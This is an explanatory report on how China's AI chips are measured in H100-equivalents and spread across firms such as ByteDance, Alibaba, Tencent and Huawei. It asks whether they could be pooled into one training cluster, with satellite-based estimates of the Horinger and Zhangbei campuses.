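# How China's AI compute is spread across firms, and whether it could be pooled into one very large training cluster

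## What is being counted and what a training cluster is

Compute is the capacity to do the arithmetic that trains and runs artificial intelligence (AI) models. Most of it is in specialised chips in data centres. Developers have made their models more capable partly by using more compute for each one. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), a survey of more than 500 systems, reports that the compute used for the most notable models has grown 4.1-fold a year since 2010. How much compute a country can use for one model has therefore become a policy issue, especially between the United States, whose firms design the fastest chips, and China, whose firms can legally buy only some of them.

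In *How Much Compute Does China Have?* (April 2026), the newsletter ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese organisations have access to about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, a unit explained below, with a 90% range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million. The research group Epoch AI estimates in *Colossus 2* (2026) that the American data centre with the most compute, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Memphis, holds about 1.11 million. China's total is roughly two and a half times that. But in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimate that Huawei's campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, the best documented of China's largest sites, holds 81,000, or about 7% of Colossus 2.

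The figures are compatible because China's compute is spread across many owners and places. Pooling it would mean using compute from many owners for one training run, the continuous job that sets or adjusts a model's parameters (the numbers, often hundreds of billions of them, that determine its output). Whether China could do that depends partly on what the unit of compute measures and what makes a group of chips a cluster.

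### The H100-equivalent

AI chips differ too much in speed for a plain count to mean much, so analysts convert them into a common unit named after Nvidia's H100 chip. The rule in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) is a single division:

H100-equivalents (H100e) per chip = the chip's peak 8-bit operations per second ÷ 1,979 trillion

An 8-bit operation is a multiplication or addition on numbers that each occupy eight binary digits, a low-precision format that AI models tolerate well. Huawei's Ascend 910C AI chip has a peak of roughly 1,500 trillion such operations per second. Dividing that by the H100's 1,979 trillion gives 0.76 H100e per chip, the value that Cottier and Bye use. Their central estimate for Horinger is 105,000 of these chips, or about 80,000 H100e, plus about 8,000 older Ascend 910Bs. Nvidia's B200 and B300, the chips in Colossus 2, count for about 2.5 H100e each.

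NVIDIA's datasheet lists 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second for the H100, twice the divisor in Epoch's rule, because NVIDIA assumes the chip can skip half the values in a calculation as zeros. Mixing the two conventions would make an estimate wrong by a factor of two. The Chinese government's official totals, given in exaflops (billions of billions of operations per second), are even harder to convert because they use different measurement standards, as The Star's *China’s dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates* (2026) points out.

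The H100-equivalent measures only peak arithmetic speed. For the Chinese fleet, its most important omission is memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can fetch stored numbers. Bandwidth matters most in inference, the running of a finished model to answer users or do tasks. To produce each fragment of text, the chips must fetch the model's parameters from memory, but they do only about two operations with each parameter for each user. An H100 can fetch 3.35 trillion bytes per second, and in the time it takes to fetch one byte it could do about 590 operations. Operators narrow this gap by processing many users' requests together, but much of the chips' arithmetic capacity still often goes unused.

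Nvidia designed the H20 for China with about 15% of the arithmetic performance of its contemporary, the H200, but unusually high memory bandwidth. ChinaTalk judges it arguably better than the H100 at serving users. Chinese customers bought nearly 1.5 million H20s, which add only about 224,000 H100e to the national total. That figure understates how many users China can serve with these chips, but it is a fairer measure of their value for training, which depends more on arithmetic.

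Number formats distort the comparison in both directions. The developer DeepSeek trains its models in FP8, an 8-bit format for numbers with a floating decimal point, and the Ascend 910C has no native support for it, according to Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*. Its 8-bit rating refers to whole numbers, so 0.76 overstates its value for a run in DeepSeek's format. Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the B200, can also work with 4-bit numbers at about double the speed, and the unit gives it no credit for this. The choice has large effects: the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, put the American lead in AI compute produced in 2026 at anywhere from 21-fold to 49-fold, depending on whether it rated Blackwell chips at 8 bits or 4. (Both figures assume no chip exports to China and no smuggling.)

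The count also leaves out the speed of the links between chips. The H800, which Nvidia built for Chinese buyers, has slower connections to other chips than the H100 but almost the same arithmetic speed, so each one still counts as a full H100e. Real work also falls short of the peak arithmetic speed used in the count. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025), a paper on a Huawei system of 384 Ascend chips, reports tests in which multiplying large grids of 8-bit numbers used 77% to 83% of the available arithmetic. A whole training job achieves less than this single, favourable operation because chips also spend time waiting for data and for each other.

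ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal*, a reply to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, combines these omissions in a thought experiment. Two imaginary countries have 2 million H100e each. One has about 1.55 million chips, with 300,000 of the newest in a handful of purpose-built data centres. The other has about 7 million, most of them old or suited to inference, and its 50,000 best chips are scattered over several clusters. ChinaTalk concludes that only the first country could train the next generation of leading models. The example assumes much of its conclusion, since it makes the second country's compute weak and dispersed from the start, but it does show that countries with equal totals can differ greatly in what they can train.

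According to a leaked transcript reported by Tech Buzz China, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that the company's allocation of about 16,000 Huawei accelerators was worth about 4,000 of Nvidia's B-series chips, a ratio of four to one. This allows a rough check on the H100e ratings, which imply a ratio of 3.3 to one if the accelerators were 910Cs. Liang therefore rated the Huawei chips somewhat lower against Nvidia's than the H100e ratings do.

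### Fleets, sites and clusters

A fleet is all the AI chips that a firm or country owns or rents, wherever they are. Fleet totals depend on what is counted. Epoch AI distinguishes the compute a developer uses from the compute it owns, because cloud companies own nearly all the chips that OpenAI and Anthropic use. Chinese firms also rent chips in data centres outside China, which is known as remote access. ChinaTalk includes those chips and smuggled ones in its total of 2.8 million, whereas Epoch AI's estimates of chip ownership do not explicitly model smuggling into mainland China.

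A site is one data centre campus. Under Epoch AI's definition, its buildings share a hardware owner or operator, usually lie less than 10 km apart, and "may or may not be networked together". A cluster is a set of chips with links fast enough for them to work on one training job, so the chips at a site do not necessarily form a cluster. By 2025 the leading clusters had more than 100,000 chips.

Colossus 2 illustrates the difference. A SpaceX securities filing describes a first cluster there of about 110,000 Nvidia GB200 processors, which Epoch AI converts to 278,000 H100e. A second cluster of 110,000 GB300s follows, then an expansion by at least 220,000 more. SpaceX's AI division, Anthropic and the coding company Cursor all use the campus. A single training run there could therefore use at most the campus total of 1.11 million H100e, and using all of it would displace the other users. Which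 site is largest also depends on the measure. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks Amazon's New Carlisle campus, with about 1,037 megawatts for computing equipment, ahead of Colossus 2, with 946.

### Why training needs chips close together

A large training run consists of many thousands of steps. At each step, the developer's software divides a batch of text or other data among groups of chips, each with its own copy of the model. Each group calculates how the model's parameters should change to fit its share of the data better. The groups then combine their corrections and apply the same update to every copy before the next step begins.

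If a model has one trillion parameters and each correction takes two bytes, one full set of corrections is two terabytes. A connection of 10 gigabits per second, which is fast for an office building, would need about 27 minutes to send one set. Sending a set at each of 100,000 steps would take about five years for the transfers alone. Training clusters avoid this delay by connecting the chips with many fast links that work in parallel, and by sending some corrections while the chips are still calculating others.

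Chips within each copy of the model exchange even more data. A model of this size does not fit on one chip, so engineers split it over many, which must pass intermediate results to one another several times within a single step. Even inside one server, the links between chips are slower than the chips' memory. According to ChinaTalk's article, eight B200s can together read 64 terabytes per second from their own memory but exchange only 14.4 terabytes per second with one another. The rate is lower between racks, and usually much lower still between buildings or cities. Chips must wait whenever they need a result from elsewhere, so one slow link or group of chips can hold up the whole run. Developers therefore spend heavily on networking, and a chip's location matters almost as much as its speed.

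For inference, by contrast, a small group of chips can hold a copy of the finished model and answer requests without communicating with any other group, so an operator can spread the work over dozens of sites with little loss. Much of any national fleet is used for inference. In Nick Corvino's estimate of Chinese demand for compute, a companion piece for ChinaTalk, the largest category of inference was businesses' use of AI models. Corvino could not establish how much compute surveillance and recommendation systems use. Chips doing this work are included in the fleet total, but a planner could not move them to a training run without cutting off the people and firms who rely on them.

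Training has stages with different hardware needs. Pre-training, the long first stage on broad data, fits the description above most closely. Post-training then shapes the model's skills and behaviour, often by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the developer's software rewards the better attempts. Producing those attempts is inference, which a developer can run on more loosely connected groups of chips. How difficult it is to "train" a model on Chinese chips can therefore depend on which stage a company means. Tech Buzz China notes that Huawei did not specify the stage when it described the use of Ascend hardware for a DeepSeek model.

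### The export controls that shaped the Chinese fleet

The mix of chips in China results largely from rules that the US Commerce Department has changed repeatedly. The purchase figures here come from ChinaTalk, which based them mostly on Epoch AI's data.

- October 2022: the department restricted sales of Nvidia's A100 and other AI chips, with limits on both arithmetic and network bandwidth. Chinese customers had by then bought some 198,000 A100s. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which had slower links.
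- October 2023: the department extended the restrictions to the A800 and H800. Chinese customers had bought about 121,000 and 116,000 of them in the year between. Nvidia then designed the H20 to fit the stricter limits on arithmetic.
- April 2025: the H20 came under restriction in its turn, after sales of nearly 1.5 million.
- January 2026: the US government adopted a policy of licensing sales of the H200, which matches the H100 in arithmetic. In April ChinaTalk still described Chinese orders as "in regulatory limbo" and left them out of its total.
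- November 2026: a new rule extended licensing to chips in data centres that rent significant computing power to Chinese companies.

The H200 decision could matter more than all earlier legal sales combined. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), considers exports of 3 million H200s. These would count as about 3 million H100e, more than ChinaTalk's central estimate of all the AI compute China can now use. CFR expected exports on that scale to let China build some of the world's largest AI data centres.

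The export controls have left China with several generations of Nvidia chips, some with slowed links and many best suited to inference, along with smuggled chips and a growing stock of Ascends. This mix is hard to pool because the faster chips sit idle for part of every training step until the slower ones finish, unless engineers divide the work unevenly to suit each type.

### Three ways of pooling

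The most literal way to pool compute is to move existing servers to one campus with enough power, cooling and network equipment. This would require no new chips, but the owners would lose whatever computing the old installations were doing, and chips that Chinese firms rent abroad would stay where they are.

Directing new chips to one site would avoid taking chips from existing services. The size of the cluster would then depend on how many chips Chinese firms could make or import during the months or years it took to fill. Constructing the buildings may be easier than getting the chips. The Chinese energy company Envision built the first 120 megawatts of its Galaxy campus in Inner Mongolia in under a year and plans to reach 800 megawatts by the end of 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *China builds massive 800-megawatt AI data center campus to rival US Stargate*. The computing power of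 such a campus would depend on the chips installed. Horinger has about 480 H100e per megawatt, based on figures in Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). At that rate, 800 megawatts would support around 380,000 H100e, about a third of Colossus 2.

Linking sites over long-distance fibre would let several data centres work on the same training run without moving the chips. Owners could keep their hardware, but the data centres would have to exchange corrections after every step, unless the developer found a way to do so less often. A government could also combine methods, for instance by sending new chips to a few neighbouring sites and linking those.

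China has an official plan to connect its data centres. The Star reported that Zhang Yunming, vice-minister of industry and information technology, has described a nationwide computing grid of national, local and smaller "edge" centres. The stated aim is to make computing power widely available and affordable for small businesses. A grid can do that by sending each job to whichever centre has room, and the centres do not need to exchange results at every step. The plan is therefore weak evidence that China intends to train one model across them all.

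## Which firms hold China's AI chips

Several research groups have estimated how many AI chips China as a whole can use, but there is much less evidence on how many each firm holds. In *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Epoch AI gives a separate estimate for each large American cloud company but groups all Chinese buyers together, leaving the breakdown by customer for later work. Most of the evidence on individual Chinese firms concerns their budgets, orders and leases, and it often comes from unnamed sources in the press.

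### National totals

ChinaTalk reached its April 2026 figure of 2.8 million H100e by counting the chips that Chinese firms bought legally, smuggled in, made at home or rented abroad. It was confident of the figure only to within an order of magnitude, mainly because outsiders can see little of the smuggling and renting.

Corvino's piece for ChinaTalk reached the same number by estimating demand. Corvino estimated that Chinese AI services need about 237,000 H100e running continuously. Chips assigned to this work are busy only about 55% of the time, so the services need about 431,000 in place. Training adds 128,000, for a minimum of about 558,000. Corvino then assumed that only 20% of all the chips China has bought are at work at any moment, with the rest in transit, in reserve or between jobs, which brings the total to about 2.8 million. The total would be 1.9 million if 30% were at work and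 5.6 million if 10% were. Because it depends so heavily on this uncertain assumption, the match between the two pieces is weak confirmation.

Later estimates are higher. The Institute for Progress calculated in October 2026 that China would have access to 4.6 million H100e by the end of the year and 8.8 million by the end of 2027, according to Live Trading News' *United States vs China* (2026). In November, ChinaTalk published results from a new model in which rented chips make up about a fifth of China's compute, or roughly 1.2 million H100e, which implies a national total of about 6 million.

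Epoch AI's ownership figure is much lower. It estimates that Chinese companies held just over 5% of the world's leading AI chips by computing power at the end of 2025, or a little over 1 million of about 20 million H100e. That excludes smuggled chips, which Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimated at a median of 660,000 H100e, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. It described the median as roughly a third of China's compute, which implies a total of about 2 million H100e with smuggled chips included.

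| Estimate | Refers to | What it counts | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | End of 2025 | Chips owned, from official channels | Just over 1 million |
| Epoch AI | End of 2025 | The same, plus smuggled chips | About 2 million |
| ChinaTalk | April 2026 | Owned, smuggled and rented chips | 2.8 million (1.8 to 4.8 million) |
| Institute for Progress | End of 2026 | Owned, smuggled and rented chips | 4.6 million |
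| ChinaTalk, newer model | November 2026 | Owned, smuggled and rented chips | About 6 million |
| Institute for Progress | End of 2027 | Owned, smuggled and rented chips | 8.8 million |

Differences in coverage and date explain most of this spread. The Institute for Progress puts Chinese chipmakers' additions during 2026 alone at nearly 1 million H100e, more than half of the difference between 2.8 million and 4.6 million. The gap between 4.6 million and 6 million is harder to explain. Both estimates are for late 2026 and include similar amounts of rented compute, so they must differ mostly in their counts of chips inside China. The forecast of 8.8 million also predates the American rule of November 2026 on remote access. It was based on rented compute nearly tripling in 2027, to 2.8 million H100e, which strict enforcement of the rule would prevent.

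National totals in exaflops help little here because they mix measurement standards. Global Times reported that the research firm IDC and the server maker Inspur forecast 2,576.5 exaflops of "intelligent computing" in 2026, up 87.9% in a year. That equals 1.3 million H100e if the figure counts 8-bit operations, or 2.6 million if it counts 16-bit operations, which an H100 performs at half the speed. The forecast came without a number format or a list of the chips included, so it can't be used to tell which of the estimates above is closest.

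### The internet companies

ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, appears to be the largest private holder. It has bought more AI processors than any other Chinese firm and budgeted nearly 160 billion yuan ($23 billion) for AI in 2026, more than half of it for chips, according to Caixin Global's *How ByteDance Pulled Ahead in China's AI Race* (2026). By May it had raised its planned spending by at least 25% and was giving Chinese chips a larger share, Feng (2026) reported in *ByteDance raises 2026 capex by at least 25% amid AI boom*. The new total was more than 200 billion yuan (about $30 billion), according to The Decoder's *ByteDance plans over $30 billion for AI expansion*.

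Bloomberg reported a far higher number in a story carried by The Straits Times, *TikTok owner ByteDance said to weigh spending as much as $89 billion* (the headline is in Singapore dollars). People familiar with the plans said ByteDance was discussing up to US$70 billion of capital spending in 2026, against about $25 billion in 2025. They described the figures as preliminary. Because the reports differ so much, ByteDance's budget is a poor guide to how many chips it has.

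Orders are more specific, but ByteDance may not have received the chips it wanted. Tom's Hardware's *TikTok owner ByteDance to reportedly purchase $14 billion worth of Nvidia AI* says the company spent 85 billion yuan on Nvidia chips in 2025 and planned to spend 100 billion yuan (about $14 billion) on H200s in 2026. EqualOcean's *ByteDance Targets RMB 160bn Capital Expenditure for AI in 2026* gives a price of about $20,000 per H200. At that price, ByteDance could have bought about 700,000 chips, worth a quarter of ChinaTalk's April total for the whole country. But EqualOcean describes test orders for only 20,000, and China has since effectively blocked H200 imports to favour domestic chips, according to Hindustan Times.

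ByteDance has turned to several other suppliers. It reportedly planned to buy at least 50,000 inference chips from the Shanghai company Iluvatar CoreX (Chen, 2026, *ByteDance's reported AI chip orders mark breakthrough for Chinese GPU maker*). It also considered ordering about $5.7 billion of Huawei chips, according to Znews' *Công ty mẹ TikTok chi 14 tỷ USD cho Nvidia*, a Vietnamese report that draws on the Financial Times.

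ByteDance took about 500 megawatts of capacity from the data-centre operator Vnet to house more hardware, Cao and Cai (2026) reported in *Vnet is said to secure data centre deal with TikTok owner ByteDance*. At the density of Huawei's Horinger campus, that capacity would hold about 240,000 H100e, though ByteDance also wants the space for storage. The order was a record for Vnet, but it is only about 3% of the nearly 16 gigawatts that AI and high-performance computing sites in China will have at the end of 2026, a total calculated from figures in Rystad Energy's *China's data center capacity set to top 60 GW by 2030*.

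Much of ByteDance's best hardware is outside China. The Wall Street Journal reported in March that the company was assembling more than $2.5 billion of Nvidia's Blackwell systems through a Singaporean cloud provider, according to Trivium China's *ByteDance taps cloud loophole to access Nvidia chips* (2026). DayOne, which runs the two largest Malaysian sites that Epoch AI links to Chinese tenants, earns 69% of its revenue from a single customer, which ChinaTalk believes is ByteDance. EqualOcean notes that companies usually record leased compute as an operating expense, so ByteDance's capital spending understates how much compute it can use.

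Alibaba spent 126 billion yuan (about $18 billion) on capital projects in the year to March 2026, according to The Straits Times. It has a large cloud business and its own chip unit, T-Head. It planned to spend more than Tencent on Nvidia hardware overseas in 2027, according to *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026), a Reuters story published by AsiaOne. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has warned that its shortage of computing power could worsen over the next two years. In November Wu also said Alibaba might lower its long-term target of 20 gigawatts of data-centre capacity.

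ByteDance and Alibaba together asked the US Commerce Department to let them install 1.12 million H200s in their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand. ChinaTalk reports that the department returned the applications without acting on them. Approval would have roughly doubled the compute that Chinese firms use abroad.

Tencent, which owns WeChat, spent 79.2 billion yuan (about $11 billion) on capital projects in 2025. It had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan on Nvidia chips in 2027, but AsiaOne's sources said it might move as much as half of its Nvidia budget to Chinese suppliers. In early November 2026, the American cloud company Oracle cancelled Tencent's reported five-year lease of 100,000 chips after US officials raised concerns. If those were Blackwells, they would have equalled about 250,000 H100e, three times the compute of Huawei's Horinger campus.

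Baidu, which runs China's main search engine, has the least-known chip holdings of the four, and there is no public estimate of its fleet in H100-equivalents. Its Kunlunxin unit designs AI chips and has a small share of the Chinese market. TSMC of Taiwan and Samsung of South Korea, which manufacture chips, have begun to pause shipments to Baidu and ByteDance under the November rule, according to ChinaTalk.

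Orders for the Chinese market have often involved very large sums but bought much less computing power than those sums suggest. Firms including ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered at least $16 billion of H20s in the first quarter of 2025, the South China Morning Post reported. Even if ByteDance had every H20 that Nvidia sold in China, it would hold only 8% of ChinaTalk's April total.

The companies' fleets are also becoming less alike. For 2027, AsiaOne's sources expect Alibaba to spend more on T-Head's chips and ByteDance to spend more on its own designs, while still buying from Huawei and another Chinese chipmaker, Cambricon. Huawei will probably remain Tencent's largest domestic supplier, and Tencent may also spend more with Enflame, a chipmaker it backs. Each company is protecting itself against American controls this way, but a planner who wanted to combine their newest chips would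 have to make at least four or five designs work together.

### Huawei, the telecom carriers and local governments

Huawei makes chips, sells them to other companies and runs a cloud service on them. It had about 28% of the Chinese market for AI chips in the first half of 2026, against Nvidia's 34%, according to Live Trading News. But Epoch AI found that Huawei had overtaken Nvidia as China's leading source of AI computing power by early 2026. Chip speed helps explain the difference, since most of the Nvidia chips that China bought in the preceding years were H20s, each with about a fifth of the arithmetic speed of a Huawei Ascend 910C.

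It is unclear how many Ascend chips Huawei has kept. The company says it has put more than 1,000 of its Atlas 900 A3 SuperPoD systems into operation, according to the Russian technology site ServerNews. A full system has 384 chips, so 1,000 would contain about 290,000 H100e. But customers own many of these systems, and Epoch AI assigns all Ascend chips to Chinese buyers as a group. The Horinger estimate is still the firmest figure for Huawei's own fleet.

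Unlike the internet companies, Huawei can influence which firms get new chips. Its customers are competing for a limited supply. AsiaOne's sources said domestic production could not keep up with demand, and according to the Hindustan Times, Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance are first in line for the best Chinese chips.

The three state-owned telecom carriers, China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom, also run data centres and sell cloud computing. They play a modest part in AI development but may matter more for pooling, since the government already controls them. There is no public estimate of their AI chips in H100-equivalents, and the exaflops problem applies to them too.

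Local governments and their partners have built many smaller computing centres. The American intelligence company Strider and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, counted more than 250 specialised AI data centres in a national construction campaign (Strider, 2025). Chinese organisations owned 207 of them, of which 106 were operating. The researchers also identified 856 organisations with some part in the campaign, but far fewer own chips. The 856 include parent companies and other participants, and only 318 were direct stakeholders.

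The count of sites is better evidence of dispersal than of capacity, because it doesn't include the number of chips at each centre. *Full Stack* (2025), a study of Chinese industrial policy by the American research organisation RAND, criticised the state's allocation of AI chips to companies as inefficient. Some of these local centres have stood partly idle, so taking their chips would disrupt less work, but there is no reliable figure for how many H100e they hold in total.

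### The labs that mostly rent

DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai (also called Zhipu) and MiniMax are among China's best-known AI developers, but they have little hardware of their own and no large internet business to pay for data centres. The Hindustan Times article describes them as unprofitable and much more exposed to the new American controls than the internet companies, because they lack the large stockpiles of Nvidia chips those companies are believed to have.

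Spending data give an upper limit on the compute of two of them, MiniMax and Z.ai. In *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Epoch AI found that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the two combined. Anthropic's cloud bill that year was reportedly $6.8 billion, so the two Chinese labs together spent less than $680 million. At $2 an hour for an H100, a typical rental price that year, this would have paid for fewer than 39,000 H100e running all year.

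DeepSeek's reported allocation of Huawei accelerators would be equivalent to around 12,000 H100e if they are 910Cs. DeepSeek also has access to Nvidia chips. It disclosed using 2.788 million H800-hours to train its V3 model, equivalent to 2,000 chips running for about two months. Corvino suspects Chinese labs understate such numbers and raised this one by half. The disclosed figure is weak evidence of the size of DeepSeek's whole fleet, because a developer also needs chips for experiments and for serving users.

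There is no public estimate of Moonshot's chip fleet, but the company clearly depends on rented chips. It warned that losing overseas access could lengthen the gap between its major releases from six months to more than a year, Reuters reported, and Z.ai had already fallen behind schedule on its next flagship model. An analysis by Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, found signs of Blackwell chips in six leading models from four Chinese labs. ChinaTalk points out that these labs must have either rented the chips or obtained smuggled ones.

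### How American compute is divided

Epoch AI's estimates for the United States are more detailed. They cover the compute that each of five leading labs could use at the end of 2025, whether or not the lab owned it. The figures in this table come from Epoch AI.

| Lab | H100e, end of 2025 | 90% range | Main owners of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
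| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million | Meta |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.64 million | 0.59 to 0.79 million | SpaceX |

The five labs had about 6.1 million H100e between them, more than twice ChinaTalk's estimate for all of China a few months later. The evidence for these figures varies in quality. OpenAI published its own power capacity, and SpaceX has described its data centres in securities filings. The Anthropic figure is based partly on a leaked memo in which OpenAI estimated Anthropic's capacity. For Google and Meta, Epoch AI had to estimate what share of the parent company's chips goes to the AI lab rather than to other work, such as advertising systems. That share could plausibly be anywhere from a third to well over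 half.

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle own over 70% of the world's AI compute, and Google alone has about 5 million H100e. Large owners can rent out very large blocks of compute, sometimes to direct competitors. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for all of the Colossus 1 data centre and part of Colossus 2. Colossus 1 has about 280,000 H100e, which is more arithmetic capacity than all the H20s China ever bought.

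The American lead in spending is larger still. Goldman Sachs projected that the five American companies would spend about $764 billion on capital investment in 2026, against about $102 billion for Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance combined, according to Live Trading News. The American companies would average about $153 billion each, about 50% more than the four Chinese companies' total.

Neither total measures AI chips directly. Amazon's figure includes warehouses, and the Chinese total would miss most overseas leases. Building data centres is also cheaper in China, and Ke Yan, an analyst at DZT Research, told Bloomberg that accounting for local costs makes the gap narrower than it looks. These corrections could shrink the ratio of 7.5 to one considerably, but they are unlikely to close the gap. AsiaOne's sources expect growth in Chinese cloud companies' AI investment to slow.

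### Whether China's compute is more dispersed

American compute is also split among rivals. The five big owners had at least 14 million H100e at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI's estimates for CoreWeave and xAI bring the American total to at least 15.4 million. OpenAI, the largest American lab, had 1.74 million, or at most about 11% of the total, while Google owned about a third.

ByteDance can be compared only by its spending. Its planned $30 billion is 29% of Goldman Sachs's total for the four Chinese companies. Its share of China's compute could be lower, since Huawei, the carriers and local governments also hold chips, or higher, given reports that ByteDance might spend $70 billion. But even a 20% share would be nearly twice OpenAI's share of American compute. Many small owners hold chips in China, as they do in the rest of the world. About a quarter of the compute from Nvidia's chips belongs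 to companies and institutions other than the largest American owners. On this evidence, China's AI compute is not clearly more spread out among firms than America's.

The absolute amounts are very different, however. If ByteDance had 29% of ChinaTalk's 2.8 million H100e, it would have about 800,000, less than half of what OpenAI had at the end of 2025. To match OpenAI, it would have needed 62% of the compute available to China. An American lab can therefore build a very large cluster with a small part of the national fleet, while a Chinese lab would need many of its rivals' chips as well as its own.

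Commercial contracts are also less likely to bring Chinese compute together. China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. The independent labs therefore cannot easily pay for leases like Anthropic's. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent could afford such leases, but they are training competing models. All three are also short of advanced chips, so each has a strong reason to keep the ones it has.

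## The largest AI clusters in China and the United States

How large a training run a company could start today depends less on how many chips it has in total than on how many are in one place. Chinese companies rarely publish that second number, so outsiders rely mostly on satellite images. The most thorough study of a Chinese site is Cottier and Bye's November 2026 report on Huawei's campus at Horinger.

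### How Epoch AI estimated Horinger's capacity

Chips are invisible from above, but the equipment that cools them usually is not. A data centre turns almost all its electricity into heat, so rows of large fans or cooling towers stand on its roof or beside it. Under the procedure in Epoch AI's *Methodology*, an analyst identifies the type of cooling unit, counts the units, and measures their fans and floor space. A statistical model fitted to the specifications of hundreds of commercial products then gives the heat that each unit can remove. From this the analyst calculates IT power, the electricity available to the computing hardware alone:

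IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for the heat that power supplies and lighting give off.

At a Google building in Omaha, this method gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts (MW), almost exactly the figure in a permit document. The method works badly when the analyst misidentifies equipment. Epoch AI once got an unrealistic 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft site in Wisconsin because it mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. Epoch AI's error analysis suggests that about 80% of its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

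Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* reports that Cottier and Bye found four buildings at Horinger with dense cooling and a combined capacity of 286 MW. Three were already operating. Epoch AI gives lower figures for IT power, 170 MW for the three buildings and 216 MW for all four. An adjustment for empty racks probably explains the difference. Equipment reportedly fills about 76% of the racks in the Horinger New Area, the development zone around the campus, and 76% of 286 MW is 217 MW. But that rate is an average for the zone, and if Huawei's own halls were full, the three buildings would have about a third more compute than Epoch AI estimates.

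To estimate which chips use the power, Epoch AI assumes that a building receives the mix of chips its owner was buying, or in Huawei's case selling, about one quarter before the building opened. It then divides the building's power by what each chip draws, including its share of the servers and network equipment, to get the number of chips. For Horinger, this gives about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 Ascend 910Bs, at roughly 1.5 kilowatts per chip. Together they come to 81,000 H100e. If the power estimate is off by up to a factor of 1.4, the true figure could be anywhere from 58,000 to 113,000 H100e, even if the chip mix is right.

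Cottier and Bye checked the power estimate against the capacity of the campus substation (304 MW) and backup generators (230 MW). Epoch AI normally multiplies IT power by 1.2 to 1.4 to include cooling and other needs, so four buildings with 216 MW of computing equipment would draw between 259 and 302 MW at their peak. The substation could just supply that. The generators fall somewhat short, but operators sometimes install less backup than their peak load. Both capacities are too low for a campus several times larger than the estimate.

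Local government officials count 146,000 petaflops (millions of billions of operations per second) of AI computing in the whole Horinger New Area, which has 62 data centre projects at various stages, according to ABC Color's *Mongolia Interior, la región china que pasa de la ganadería* (2026). Epoch AI estimates that Huawei alone has 160,000 petaflops there, measured in 8-bit operations. Both figures can be right only if the officials count 16-bit operations, which would reduce Huawei's figure to 80,000 petaflops. In that case, the zone has about 148,000 H100e, and Huawei owns a little over half of it.

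Huawei started clearing the land in October 2023. Epoch AI estimated when each building opened from details in the images, such as the coloured blur of moving fan blades or cars parked outside. The first building was running by June 2025 with about 19,000 H100e. A second was running by May 2026, which brought the total to 41,000, and a third by August, which brought it to 81,000. Epoch AI expects the fourth to open in late December 2026 and bring the campus to 104,000.

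The only other building under construction in August 2026 should open in early 2028 and raise the total to 141,000 H100e and 351 MW. It can reportedly hold 100,000 of Huawei's newer Ascend 950 chips. It would add 135 MW but only 37,000 H100e, because Epoch AI's figures imply that each Ascend 950DT counts for about half an H100, compared with 0.76 for the 910C. According to one report, which Epoch AI has not confirmed, a second phase could expand the campus to as many as 50 buildings.

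### Other sites in China

Alibaba's campus at Zhangbei, in Hebei province, has almost the same IT power as Horinger, 169 MW. But Epoch AI's *Alibaba Zhangbei* estimates its capacity at 32,000 H100e, on the view that its chips are Nvidia H20s. That would be about 210,000 chips, or one in seven of all the H20s sold in China. Epoch AI had earlier listed the campus at 130,000 H100e, about four times as much, which is roughly what the same power would support if the chips were H100s. All estimates of this kind are open to such revisions because satellite images show a site's power far better than its chips. The current figure also assumes that the newer half of the campus would be working by January 2026. In the latest images, from December 2025, snow lay in some of the fan openings on the newer buildings, so those chillers were probably not running.

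Huawei's sister campus at Wuhu, in eastern China, is still being built. Xataka reports that it could reach about 151,000 H100e in December 2027, which would put it slightly ahead of Horinger.

Envision has much larger plans for its Galaxy campus in Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia. Lebanon24's *ستارغيت الصيني.. مجمع عملاق للذكاء الاصطناعي يُشيّد خلال 15 شهراً* reports that satellite images in an Al Jazeera investigation show farmland and a small village there in July 2025 and a working first phase about 15 months later. Envision says it designed the campus for up to a million AI processors and more than 2 gigawatts of power.

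Reports differ on how much of Galaxy has been built. Tom's Hardware reported 120 MW, based on a September visit by the research firm SemiAnalysis, while Lebanon24 reported that Envision handed over about 200 MW to customers in late October. Envision may have opened more halls in between, or the larger number may include cooling. At Horinger's density, a full first phase would hold between 58,000 and 96,000 H100e, so Galaxy could already rival Horinger. But the buildings may not have their chips yet, and the users are two unnamed internet companies.

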